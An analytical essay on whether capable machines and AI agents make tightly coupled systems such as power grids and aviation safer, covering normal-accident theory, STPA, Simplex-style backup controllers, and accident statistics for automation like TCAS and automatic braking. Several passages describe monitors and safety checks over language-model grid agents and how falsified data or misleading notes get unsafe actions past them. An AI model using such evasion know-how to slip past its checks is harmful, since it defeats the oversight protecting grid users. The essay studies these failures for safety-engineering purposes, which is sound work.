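That is reasonable for one system but less so for many. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a normal accident each year. Over 40 years, its chance of having at least one is about 0.4%, which its owner might ignore. For 400 such plants over the same period, the chance of at least one accident is about 80%. If better machines cut each plant's yearly risk to a tenth, that chance would fall to about 15%.

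Even if Perrow is right that accidents are inevitable, more capable machines could still prevent most of them. His theory is a much better argument against leaving safety to machines than against using them at all. To argue that they shouldn't be used, his followers would have to show that machines make accidents more frequent.

### The theory applied to AI

Maas, a legal scholar, argues that intelligent machines might create accidents of their own. Many AI systems are opaque, which adds complexity, and they act quickly within large networks, which tightens the coupling between parts. When one fails, it may be unclear whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or an attack. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses, because people may not know what one would look like. The usual remedies, such as monitoring software and automatic shutdowns, add parts that can also fail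 silently.

Speed causes trouble even without complexity. Bianchi and colleagues point out that if people and machines make errors at the same rate, the faster machine makes more errors in a given time. An operator who makes 60 decisions an hour and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a mistake about every 17 hours. A machine with the same error rate that makes 60,000 decisions an hour makes a mistake every minute. Its error rate would have to be a thousand times lower to match the operator's number of mistakes. This comparison is unfair to the machine if each of its decisions has smaller consequences, or if it can correct a mistake before it does harm.

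Bianchi and colleagues add AI to Perrow's chart. They class the AI systems of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few people had connected one model to another. They expect future systems to be both complex and tightly coupled. An AI agent with permission to run commands in a cloud service is more tightly coupled than the systems they classed.

The essay also gives an example of lost visibility. Older translation programs worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the output of each before it reached the next. A single neural network now does the whole job, with no checkpoints. The essay adds availability to Perrow's two dimensions, since far more people can obtain an AI model than a reactor, and incompleteness, since people deploy models they know will sometimes be wrong.

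Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older example, a fault called bursting in automatic controllers that adjust themselves. Engineers met it as control systems grew more complex in the 1970s and 1980s. The controller keeps a mathematical model of the plant it controls and updates the model from incoming data. During a long calm period the data vary too little to keep the model accurate, so its estimates drift. Eventually the controller starts to swing the plant back and forth. The swings produce varied data, the controller corrects its model, and the plant settles again, which baffles anyone who doesn't know the cause. A simpler controller with fixed settings cannot fail in this way, so making a machine adaptive can bring a new kind of failure, although engineers learned to reduce this one.

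Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a checklist. For each component an AI system controls, an assessor scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5 and notes how long an output takes to have an effect. The assessor also records how well people can observe the system, how often they do so and how easily they could correct it. To estimate the worst possible damage, the assessor imagines a hostile person in control of that component. SMART would probably do well on this checklist, because people review its suggestions before any aircraft changes route. An agent that acts alone within seconds would do worse, unless operators could switch it off without losing the service.

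*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives the most detailed account of how AI might cause a cascade of failures in infrastructure. It describes a hypothetical power grid full of learning machines. Some run household appliances and sell rooftop solar power, others pool thousands of homes into "virtual power plants", and others forecast demand or ease congestion on transmission lines.

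Each machine can observe only part of the grid, so the machines learn by trial and error to send one another signals that improve coordination. The signals are brief and efficient, but people cannot read them. They also keep changing, so security software has no stable picture of normal traffic. The arrangement works well in familiar conditions but performs badly in others. Then an attacker who has learned the signals, or a fault within the system, introduces misleading ones. The machines stop cooperating, protective functions fail and outages spread through the grid. Communication networks that need electricity may fail next, making the grid harder to control. Operators struggle to find the cause because they cannot read the signals.

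Darius and colleagues support the individual steps with separate research, including a method that cut communication between grid agents by up to 40% without harming voltage stability. They do not run the whole sequence, even in simulation. The sequence also requires grid operators to let machines invent their own signals, which the operators could refuse to do. A rule that every message must use a fixed, published format would block the cascade early. Much of the later damage comes from an attacker, so the scenario is partly about security.

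All four works offer arguments and scenarios, not measurements of how often AI causes normal accidents. The closest to a measurement is Williams and Yampolskiy's review of a public database of AI failures, in which only 8 of 92 incidents involved malicious intent. That suggests most AI failures are accidental, but it doesn't show how many came from complex interactions or how many accidents AI prevented over the same period.

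Maas allows for exceptions. An AI system is less dangerous when people have time to review its decisions, or when everyone involved wants safety and will share lessons, as he expects in transport and critical infrastructure. Power grids and air traffic control should therefore benefit from this cooperation, but when a machine must act within seconds, people have no time to review its decisions first.

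### Lost margins

Another argument against the machines is that they can encourage risk even when they work correctly. A machine that shows how close a system is to its limit gives the owners a reason to run the system closer to that limit. They then use the gain in safety to increase output. The safety researcher David Woods calls a general form of this idea the law of stretched systems, which he presents in Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*.

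Suppose a transmission line can carry 1,000 megawatts. Its operators are unsure how hot it is running, so they load it to only 700. If a fault elsewhere pushes another 200 megawatts onto the line, it carries 900 and stays in service. The owners then install a machine that tracks the line's temperature precisely, and the operators raise the load to 950. The same fault now takes the line to 1,150 megawatts and its relay disconnects it, which may start a cascade of failures.

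The machine may also make faults less frequent, so the net effect depends on the numbers. As an invented example, suppose faults push extra power onto the line ten times a year, and the machine cuts this to two. Suppose also that half of the faults add more than 50 megawatts, one in ten adds more than 200, and one in twenty adds more than 300.

| | Load | Spare capacity | Faults a year | Overloads a year |
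|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | 70% | 300 MW | 10 | 0.5 |
| With the machine, same load | 70% | 300 MW | 2 | 0.1 |
| With the machine, higher load | 80% | 200 MW | 2 | 0.2 |
| With the machine, highest load | 95% | 50 MW | 2 | 1 |

At 95%, overloads double even though the machine prevents four-fifths of the faults. At 80%, the owners carry a seventh more power than before and still have fewer overloads. Reducing the safety margin can therefore cancel the benefit of a good machine, but does not always do so.

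There are reasons to expect owners to push systems beyond safe limits. Perrow describes how American power companies took a compact reactor design from the navy and scaled it up to save money, beyond the size he thinks was safe. He thinks competition pushes owners to run many risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger". The people who gain from higher output are often not the ones who suffer in an accident. A long period without accidents can also reduce safety margins. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedures because the shortcuts are efficient and nothing goes wrong. A machine that prevents most small incidents would also remove many of the reminders that keep people careful.

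Regulators can protect the margin below a line's official limit with rules such as N-1. Under that rule, operators could not load the line to 95% if losing one neighbouring line would push another 200 megawatts onto it. But if operators use better measurements to raise the official limit, as CSIS recommends, they can obey the rule and still use up capacity that used to be an accidental reserve.

Defenders of automation can also argue that the machine replaces spare capacity with a faster response. If it can redirect power within a second, 50 megawatts of spare capacity may be as safe as 300 used to be. That could well be true while the machine is working, but if it fails when the line is at 95% of capacity, the operators who take over have much less room for error than they had before automation.

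### Using machines to loosen coupling

Perrow himself says that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled became simpler or looser over time, and that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. If technology can make systems more forgiving in this way, capable machines might help to redesign them as well as run them.

The virtual power plants that Darius and colleagues describe would give a power grid a reserve it would otherwise lack, by delaying washing machines and discharging home batteries when supply falls short. Coordinating thousands of small devices quickly enough requires automation. But the software then connects homes that used to use electricity largely independently. If every home runs the same model, one bad update could cause a common-cause failure by switching off all the batteries together.

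Maas recommends using a variety of AI designs, which makes it less likely that one flaw will spread everywhere. But variety also creates new interactions. Darius and colleagues expect trading programs that follow price trends to push energy prices too far, and programs that bet against trends to steady prices. If a third kind manipulates the other two, they expect prices to become chaotic. A grid operator would therefore need to test the programs together as well as individually.

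Slowing the machine down can also loosen coupling. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the user confirms an action before the machine takes it, and Maas would restrict a system's speed or independence outside the conditions its builders intended. At El Dorado, an automatic limit on connection attempts might have kept the flood from reaching the older routers. Such delays suit installations, updates and planning, where waiting a few minutes does little harm, but they don't help in a fast cascade.

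## The argument that safety must be engineered around the machine

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that parts can interact in ways their designers never planned, but she disagrees that people should therefore give up on the most dangerous systems. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which means backups and extra safety devices. He was right that these add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or separate parts that don't need to be connected. They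 can also protect people from accidents whose causes they didn't foresee, for example by putting lifeboats on ships.

On this view, safety depends less on how capable a machine is than on what the rest of the system lets it do. Engineers should therefore set the machine's limits before they add it to the system.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* defines safety as the absence of accidents and reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A system can have either one without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

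The parts of NASA's Mars Polar Lander were reliable, and the spacecraft crashed anyway. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The programmers took such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, and making either more reliable would not have saved the lander.

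A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks can be unreliable and still be safe. If the circuit breaks every week, trains run late, but the fault doesn't send one train into another.

Software rarely breaks the way a valve does. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), attributes most losses involving software to wrong or incomplete requirements. A machine that follows such requirements more accurately does not correct them.

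This argument is strongest against machines that only follow instructions. A capable AI agent with the lander's design documents might have asked whether the unfolding legs could be mistaken for a landing. Similarly, human operators sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, which Leveson classes as unreliable but safe behaviour. But a machine allowed to depart from a bad specification can also depart from a good one, so engineers can no longer predict its behaviour from the specification.

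### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats a system as safe as long as its controllers enforce certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, chooses actions using a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback from sensors keeps this picture up to date, and accidents often happen when it is wrong. Operators now spend much of their time supervising automation instead of controlling the plant directly. This makes it easier for them to misunderstand what the plant is doing, and Leveson expects AI to make the problem worse.

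System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe control actions before the system is built. Leveson's colleague John Thomas divides it into four steps in *STPA Introduction* (2020): the analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out what could lead to each of them.

One example is an AI that controls the voltage on a local grid with many solar farms. The losses are injuries, damaged equipment and customers without power. The hazard is a voltage outside 95% to 105% of its normal value, the range in a common American standard. In the control loop, meters send readings to the AI, which estimates the voltage along each line and sends commands to the solar farms. The farms change their output, which changes the voltage, and the meters record the result. A human operator sets the AI's targets and can switch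 it off. Some of the inverters connecting the solar panels to the grid also adjust the voltage by themselves.

One of the AI's orders is for a solar farm to cut its output, which lowers the voltage nearby. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways such an order can be unsafe. The examples and thresholds in this table are invented.

| How the order is unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
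|---|---|---|
| Not given | Strong sun pushes the voltage to 106% and the AI orders no cut | Order a cut whenever the voltage passes 104% |
| Wrongly given | Heavy demand has pulled the voltage down to 95% and the AI orders a cut, which lowers it further | Never order a cut below 97% |
| Mistimed | The AI orders the cut after the high voltage has already damaged equipment | Order the cut within ten seconds of passing 104% |
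| Wrong duration | The AI lifts the cut while the sun is still strong, or keeps it after clouds arrive | Lift the cut only when the voltage would stay between 97% and 104% without it |

The analyst then looks for causes by going around the loop. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes such as a flawed decision rule, a wrong process model, late or missing feedback, equipment that doesn't carry out an order, and conflicting orders from another controller. Suppose the grid's records show a solar farm connected to the wrong one of a line's three wires. The AI then estimates the voltage at one point as 103% when it is really 106%, so it orders no cut. The meters are accurate, and the AI has responded correctly to 103%. As with the lander, nothing has failed. A meter at that point would help, but a better decision rule would not.

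STPA needs no probabilities, so a team can start before it has a detailed design. But STPA also produces no estimate of how often an accident will happen, so it can't by itself show that an AI is safer than the people it replaces. An analyst can also leave something out. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is meant to reduce such omissions by guiding safety staff to the ways people could lose control of a system that includes AI.

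Some of the evidence for the method appears in a list of publications kept by MIT. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies tried it on real systems and reported benefits and limitations in 2024. A master's thesis on semi-automatic bullet trains in Japan describes cases, found with the method, in which a passenger could be caught undetected between the train and the platform doors even with every component working. The list also includes a blind comparison with HAZOP, an older method in which a team works through a plant's design asking what would happen if a flow or pressure deviated from its intended value. John Thomas helped to write both the FAA report and the comparison. Leveson credits the wider approach with much lower accident rates in aviation, but aircraft and training improved too, so it is hard to know how much the approach contributed. She writes that scientific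 evaluations of the new tools are only beginning.

### Organisations, incentives and benchmark scores

Managers and regulators are also controllers, because they set rules and receive reports. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, examine well-known disasters and argue that people usually knew about the dangers beforehand but their organisations did not act. They think AI developers are making the same mistakes by underestimating risks, rewarding growth over safety, working in a permanent rush, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe components make a safe system, and leaving operators and users to take the blame.

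AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for models that sort things into two classes. Suppose a model rates transformers by their risk of failure. An AUC of 0.95 means that, given a faulty transformer and a sound one, the model gives the faulty one the higher risk rating 95% of the time. The score doesn't depend on whether a repair crew is free to respond, or whether managers load the transformers more heavily because they trust the model.

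One of the paper's examples is a model used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. In the United States, less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and would have done the same harm even if it had predicted costs perfectly. The developers missed this problem although they had been concerned about bias.

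Evidence about a component can also mislead people when the component moves to a new system. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX airliner had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss tied to rising rates. The sale set off a run, and the bank collapsed.

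Kroll and colleagues also describe a way of organising work that has done better. Site reliability engineering, which large cloud companies use to keep their services running, gives each service an error budget. If managers promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, the engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the paper says that doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The budget works because managers agree to it before they know which launch it will delay. However, it is designed for outages and accepts some of them as normal, so it would hardly suit failures such as mid-air collisions.

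Nearly all of the paper's cases ended badly, so they can't show how much rushing or secrecy raises the risk. That would require a comparison with organisations that were just as rushed and secretive but had no disaster. The cases do make it harder to accept a high benchmark score as evidence that a whole system is safe. They also give reason not to treat culture as a technical fix. Appointing an official critic, for example, does little if the critic has no influence over decisions.

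### A simple controller in reserve

Leveson's principle leaves open what engineers should build around a machine they can't fully check. One answer is a protective layer of separate, simpler equipment that blocks or overrides actions leading outside defined safe limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

A Simplex system has two controllers. The more capable one does the everyday work, and nobody has to prove it correct. The other performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor gives control to the simple controller before the system leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can still keep the system safe.

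Suppose the AI on the solar grid can change the voltage by at most 0.2 percentage points a second. The monitor checks once a second, and the simple controller needs three seconds to stop a rise. In the worst case, the voltage is just below the switching point at one check and rises as fast as possible. It rises for one second before the next check and for another three before the simple controller stops it, a total of 0.8 points. To keep the voltage below 105%, the monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller at 104.2%. At the lower limit, the same calculation gives 95.8%. In general, the safety margin is the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the sum of the checking interval and the time the backup needs to stop the change.

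| Arrangement | Upper switching point | Lower switching point | Range left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup takes 3 seconds | 104.2% | 95.8% | 8.4 points |
| Same, but the AI can change the voltage twice as fast | 103.4% | 96.6% | 6.8 points |
| Backup takes 10 seconds | 102.8% | 97.2% | 5.6 points |
| Backup takes 30 seconds | 98.8% | 101.2% | None |

If the backup takes 30 seconds to respond, the upper switching point is below the lower one, so the AI could not safely be in charge at any voltage. A person might well need that long to work out what was wrong, which is why Simplex uses a machine as its backup.

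This calculation doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. The monitor needs no information about why the AI is pushing the voltage up, or whether anyone has seen the situation before. This is the best argument for protective layers because it doesn't require a list of every mistake the AI might make. It also answers part of the objection from Ashby's law that a simple device has too few responses. The backup has an easier job than the AI because it only has to keep the voltage within limits, and it can waste as much solar power as that takes.

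The calculation depends on the engineers' figures. If a power line fails, the voltage may change much faster than 0.2 points a second, whatever the AI does. The monitor must also measure the voltage accurately. A reading one point too low would delay the switch until the true voltage reached 105.2%, which is over the limit.

### Protective layers in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use a related design, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the computers that run the plant. If the pressure in a tank passes a set value, the system closes the supply valve regardless of what those computers are doing. It then leaves the plant shut down, whereas the simple controller in a Simplex system keeps the equipment running. Shutting down suits a chemical plant because a stopped plant is usually safer than a running one. An aircraft in flight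 can't stop, and shutting down a power grid is itself a failure because customers lose power.

These systems often have several sensors that vote. Suppose the sensors' errors are independent, and each sensor has a 1% chance of reading too high when the pressure is normal and a 1% chance of reading normal when the pressure is dangerous.

| Rule for shutting down | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of missing the danger |
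|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, engineers can reduce either false shutdowns or missed dangers, but only by increasing the other. A third sensor lets them reduce both. Most of that gain disappears in a common-cause failure, such as when one technician miscalibrates all three.

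Protective layers also decay. Leveson describes how deferred and inadequate maintenance had left alarms and level sensors out of order before the explosion at the Texas City refinery. The chemical plant at Bhopal had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them. Some, including the refrigeration, had been switched off. At the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, the device meant to seal the well had built-in redundancy, but faults in design and maintenance defeated it.

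Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard. On the solar grid, the owners could install so few panels on each line that full sun could never push the voltage past 105%. The AI's orders to the solar farms could then never cause an overvoltage, but the line would carry less solar power every day of the year. Protective layers are attractive largely because owners don't want to give up that power.

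### Limits on grid agents

Researchers are now designing protective layers for AI agents on power grids. In Rafy (2026), *TwinGridShield*, a language model proposes an action and a fixed-rule program calculates its effects on a model of the grid. The program releases the action only if the results stay within set limits. In simulated attacks on a small test grid, it blocked all 421 unsafe proposals. This result was almost certain, because the same grid model had determined which proposals counted as unsafe. When Rafy changed the test so that the lines could carry 20% less power than the model assumed, about 30% of the unsafe actions got through. The proposals came from a random generator set to make unsafe choices, so the tests did not measure how an AI agent would behave.

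Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested a check that uses the same data as the agent. The simulation covered 1,654 requests that would bring the voltage close to its limit. When an attacker had falsified some of the data, the check approved 95% of the unsafe requests, because it and the agent relied on the same falsified data. A check that also used readings from separate meters approved only 3.1% of them.

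The extra meters made the check stricter, and it rejected 22% of the safe requests. The test was harsh because every safe request came within about 1% of the limit, but a capable controller is also most useful for requests this close to the limit. Attacks designed to defeat the new check still got 20% of the unsafe requests past it.

Xia also put language models in the agent's role. The models often compared the grid data with the separate meters without being required to, but a misleading note or an error in the records could still lead them to approve something unsafe. The separate check blocked nearly all of those approvals. When the models had the check as a tool, they used it in at least 93% of runs, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. The check itself had missed the remaining violations. Better judgement by the agent therefore helped up to a point, after which the quality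 of the check mattered more.

Both papers rely on simulations of small grids. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It found little work in any of the four fields that combined formal proofs with monitoring during operation.

### Tasks without clear limits

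Voltage is an easy case because its safe range is a pair of numbers. Suppose instead that an AI agent is restoring a failing cloud service and is about to delete a database. The deletion might clear away a corrupted copy or destroy the customers' only records. The command is the same in both cases, so a simple monitor can't distinguish them. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) thinks the most pressing of Leveson's lessons for AI may be that the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it should not do.

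Even a simple machine can have safety rules that conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. No one can write a complete set of rules for an agent that can run thousands of different commands.

Engineers can still write cruder limits, such as stopping the agent from deleting anything it can't restore, or letting it change only one region of the service at a time. Such rules limit the damage from a wrong action, though they don't define the right one. They are weaker against harm that builds up slowly. If an agent may reconfigure 2% of the servers an hour, it can still put a bad setting on all of them in 50 hours unless someone notices. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that an agent's errors can accumulate as it repeats its cycle of observing, reasoning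 and acting.

### Lost output and false trips

A protective layer limits how much a system can do, even when the layer works well. Air traffic controllers could handle more flights if they let aircraft fly closer together, and a grid operator could accept more solar power by switching to the backup later. The law of stretched systems suggests that owners will relax these limits if the AI performs well.

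Sometimes the safety layer itself causes the accident. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993 in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software held back reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides carried at least 6.3 tons, as a safeguard against its use in the air. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and reverse thrust was not available for nine seconds, according to Thomas (2018). By then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. It crashed and two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the threshold to two tons, which made the safeguard less likely to block reverse thrust during a real landing, but also less strict.

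A false trip can spread widely when many systems use the same protective layer. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty 2024 update to a security program, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

A safety layer is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a blackout does as much damage as 100 false trips. A layer that prevents one blackout and causes 20 false trips is then worthwhile. But in a tightly coupled grid, disconnecting a healthy line at a busy time can start a blackout. If one of the 20 false trips did so, the layer would have caused as many blackouts as it prevented.

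### Whether machines can write the analysis and the proofs

Supporters of capable machines argue that the machines can help to build the limits, which is a good answer to some of these problems. A grid with 50 kinds of command and 30 operating conditions gives an STPA team 6,000 cases to consider (50 × 30 × 4), and people will be tempted to skim them. A language model could draft all 6,000, suggest conflicts between rules, and repeat the work whenever the design changed.

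Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits as tools for engineering safety-critical systems, but are a significant source of risk if engineers use them without safeguards. They warn against both relying on the models too much and rejecting them without good reason. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, asks whether AI help could create blind spots in a safety analysis that nobody notices until an accident happens. This is a particular danger in a hazard analysis, because nothing in a list of hazards shows that one is missing, and a long, well-written list may look more complete than it is.

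One precaution is to have people write their own list of hazards before they see the machine's. Suppose the people find 40 hazards, the machine finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, so that together they have found 60. If the two lists were independent, the estimated total would be about 67 (40 × 50 ÷ 30), leaving about seven that neither had found. But if the people and the machine learned from the same textbooks, they probably miss the same hazards, and the true total would be higher.

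Writing proofs is a better use of capable machines. If a separate program checks each proof, as Dalrymple proposes, it doesn't matter whether the author was a person or an unreliable AI. An AI could therefore design the simple controller for a Simplex system and prove that it keeps the voltage within limits, and engineers could accept the result without trusting the AI. The proof would still depend on the accuracy of the grid model. If the records place a solar farm on the wrong wire, the proof may not hold for the real grid.

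## What accident statistics show where machines have taken over

Accident records can include situations that nobody modelled, which a proof of safety does not cover. Several kinds of automation have been in use long enough for researchers to ask whether they prevent more accidents than they cause. To answer that well, researchers need a comparison group, to show what happens without the machine, and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours flown. Without these, a low accident count may only mean that few people used the machine.

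| Machine | How it decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking in cars | Usually a fixed rule for braking, often with learned recognition of obstacles | Crashes of cars with and without it |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft | Fixed rules | A count of apparent rescues |
| Positive train control | Fixed rules | A list of past accidents it could have prevented |
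| TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners | Fixed rules | Simulated encounters |
| ACAS X, its successor | A table of choices that a computer works out in advance | Simulated encounters and flight tests |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Largely learned | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers |

### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking brakes a car when its sensors detect that it is about to hit something. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) measured its effect unusually precisely by matching equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The study was produced by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government.

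The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared how often cars ran into the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. They used the second figure as a proxy for time on the road, because a car's own automatic brakes should have little effect on how often it is hit from behind. If cars without automatic brakes ran into 1,000 vehicles for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, cars with them would run into about 509, a reduction of 49.1% (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 41.8% (36.2% to 46.9%).

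The method would exaggerate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more drivers to hit the equipped car from behind. But even if automatic braking raised such crashes by 5%, the true reduction would still be about 47%. The result also includes any crashes caused by drivers paying less attention because they relied on the brakes, so any loss of attention has not cancelled the benefit here. PARTS knew only whether the factory had fitted the system, not whether the driver had left it on, so a system that is always on may do better.

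Other systems in the same cars achieved much less. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant injury crashes by 8.5%. Systems that only warned drivers drifting out of their lane had no significant effect on crashes in which a single car left the road. Adding automatic steering reduced those crashes by about 5%. A good result for one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even a similar one.

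### Rescued pilots and stopped trains

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is for fighter pilots who have lost consciousness or lost track of where the ground is. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, and pulls up at the last moment. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system together. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, presumably an earlier count.

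Before the system existed, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. At the same rate of deaths per crash, 12 rescues would have prevented eight or nine deaths rather than 13. The developers' counts also leave out flight hours and any equipped aircraft that hit the ground, so they don't give an accident rate. When the pilot was unconscious, a rescue is still good evidence that the system prevented a crash, because nobody else could have pulled the aircraft up.

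Positive train control can stop a train automatically if the crew makes a mistake. Congress required it after several serious accidents, including a 2008 collision at Chatsworth, California, that killed 25 people, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains crossing a switch in the wrong position, according to APTA (2021), an American public transport association.

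Trains (2021) reports that over five decades the National Transportation Safety Board investigated 154 accidents that killed 305 people and that the system could have prevented. Those deaths were a good reason to install the system, but they don't measure how well it works. The Mineta Transportation Institute credits it with helping to reduce train accidents, whose rate per million train-miles has fallen by 31% since 2005. But railways did not have the system fully in place until late 2020, and the overall rate includes many accidents it cannot prevent.

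A better test would count the four kinds of accident per train-mile on the same lines before and after installation, along with any trouble the system causes. One source for the latter would be the confidential close-call reports that *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (Hooey, Marfise and colleagues, 2021) analysed for NASA.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, uses signals from nearby aircraft to predict where they will be. If a collision looks likely, it calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance between the two aircraft, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and recommends the better option. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first system to choose a direction sends the other a message ruling out the same one.

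Collisions between airliners are so rare that researchers can't usefully compare the accident rates of aircraft with and without TCAS. Instead, they simulate encounters and count how often two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its advice.

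On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone, noticed late and told the passenger jet to descend. Almost immediately, TCAS issued instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The passenger jet's crew obeyed the controller and the cargo jet's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

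TCAS can reverse its advice when one aircraft goes the wrong way, but version 7.0, which was in use at the time of the Überlingen collision, did not do so soon enough. The same problem had contributed to a near-collision off Yaizu, Japan, in 2001. The *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, concludes that version 7.1 would probably have prevented the Überlingen collision.

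The best simulation result for TCAS covers only encounters in which both crews follow its advice, which did not happen at Überlingen. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested versions 7.0 and 7.1 in 500,000 simulated encounters. When both crews followed the advice, version 7.0 left 1.61% of the original risk and version 7.1 left 1.59%. That difference alone would hardly justify installing version 7.1, but the new version also brought substantial improvements in some of the cases where a crew ignored the advice or only one aircraft had TCAS.

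EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimates the combined risk from two remaining faults, the failure to reverse and a problem in which crews told to adjust their vertical speed did the opposite by mistake. Together these gave aircraft with version 7.0 a collision risk of 2.7 in 100 million flight hours, which was above the tolerable rate and amounted to one collision every three years in European airspace.

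At Überlingen, a safeguard created a new interaction. Without TCAS, the controller's instruction might have separated the aircraft, since the cargo jet would have had no order to descend. But TCAS has also prevented collisions that controllers missed, and the simulations suggest that it prevents far more than it causes. Part of the remedy was a clear rule that pilots must put TCAS advice ahead of a controller's instructions. Controllers now stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports that it is following TCAS.

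### From written rules to a calculated table

TCAS has so many rules that engineers find it hard to predict the effect of changing one. It also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces most of the rules with a table that lists a score for each possible action in each situation. The version for airliners defines a situation by the two aircraft's difference in height, their vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

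A computer fills in the table in advance. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of a million points and an order to climb carries a penalty of 100, to discourage unnecessary alerts. If doing nothing leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, its expected penalty is 1,000 points. If climbing reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000, its expected penalty is 110 points, 10 for the remaining risk and 100 for the order, so climbing is better. The computer starts with the moments just before a possible collision and works backwards, so the expected penalty for acting now takes account of what the aircraft could still do later.

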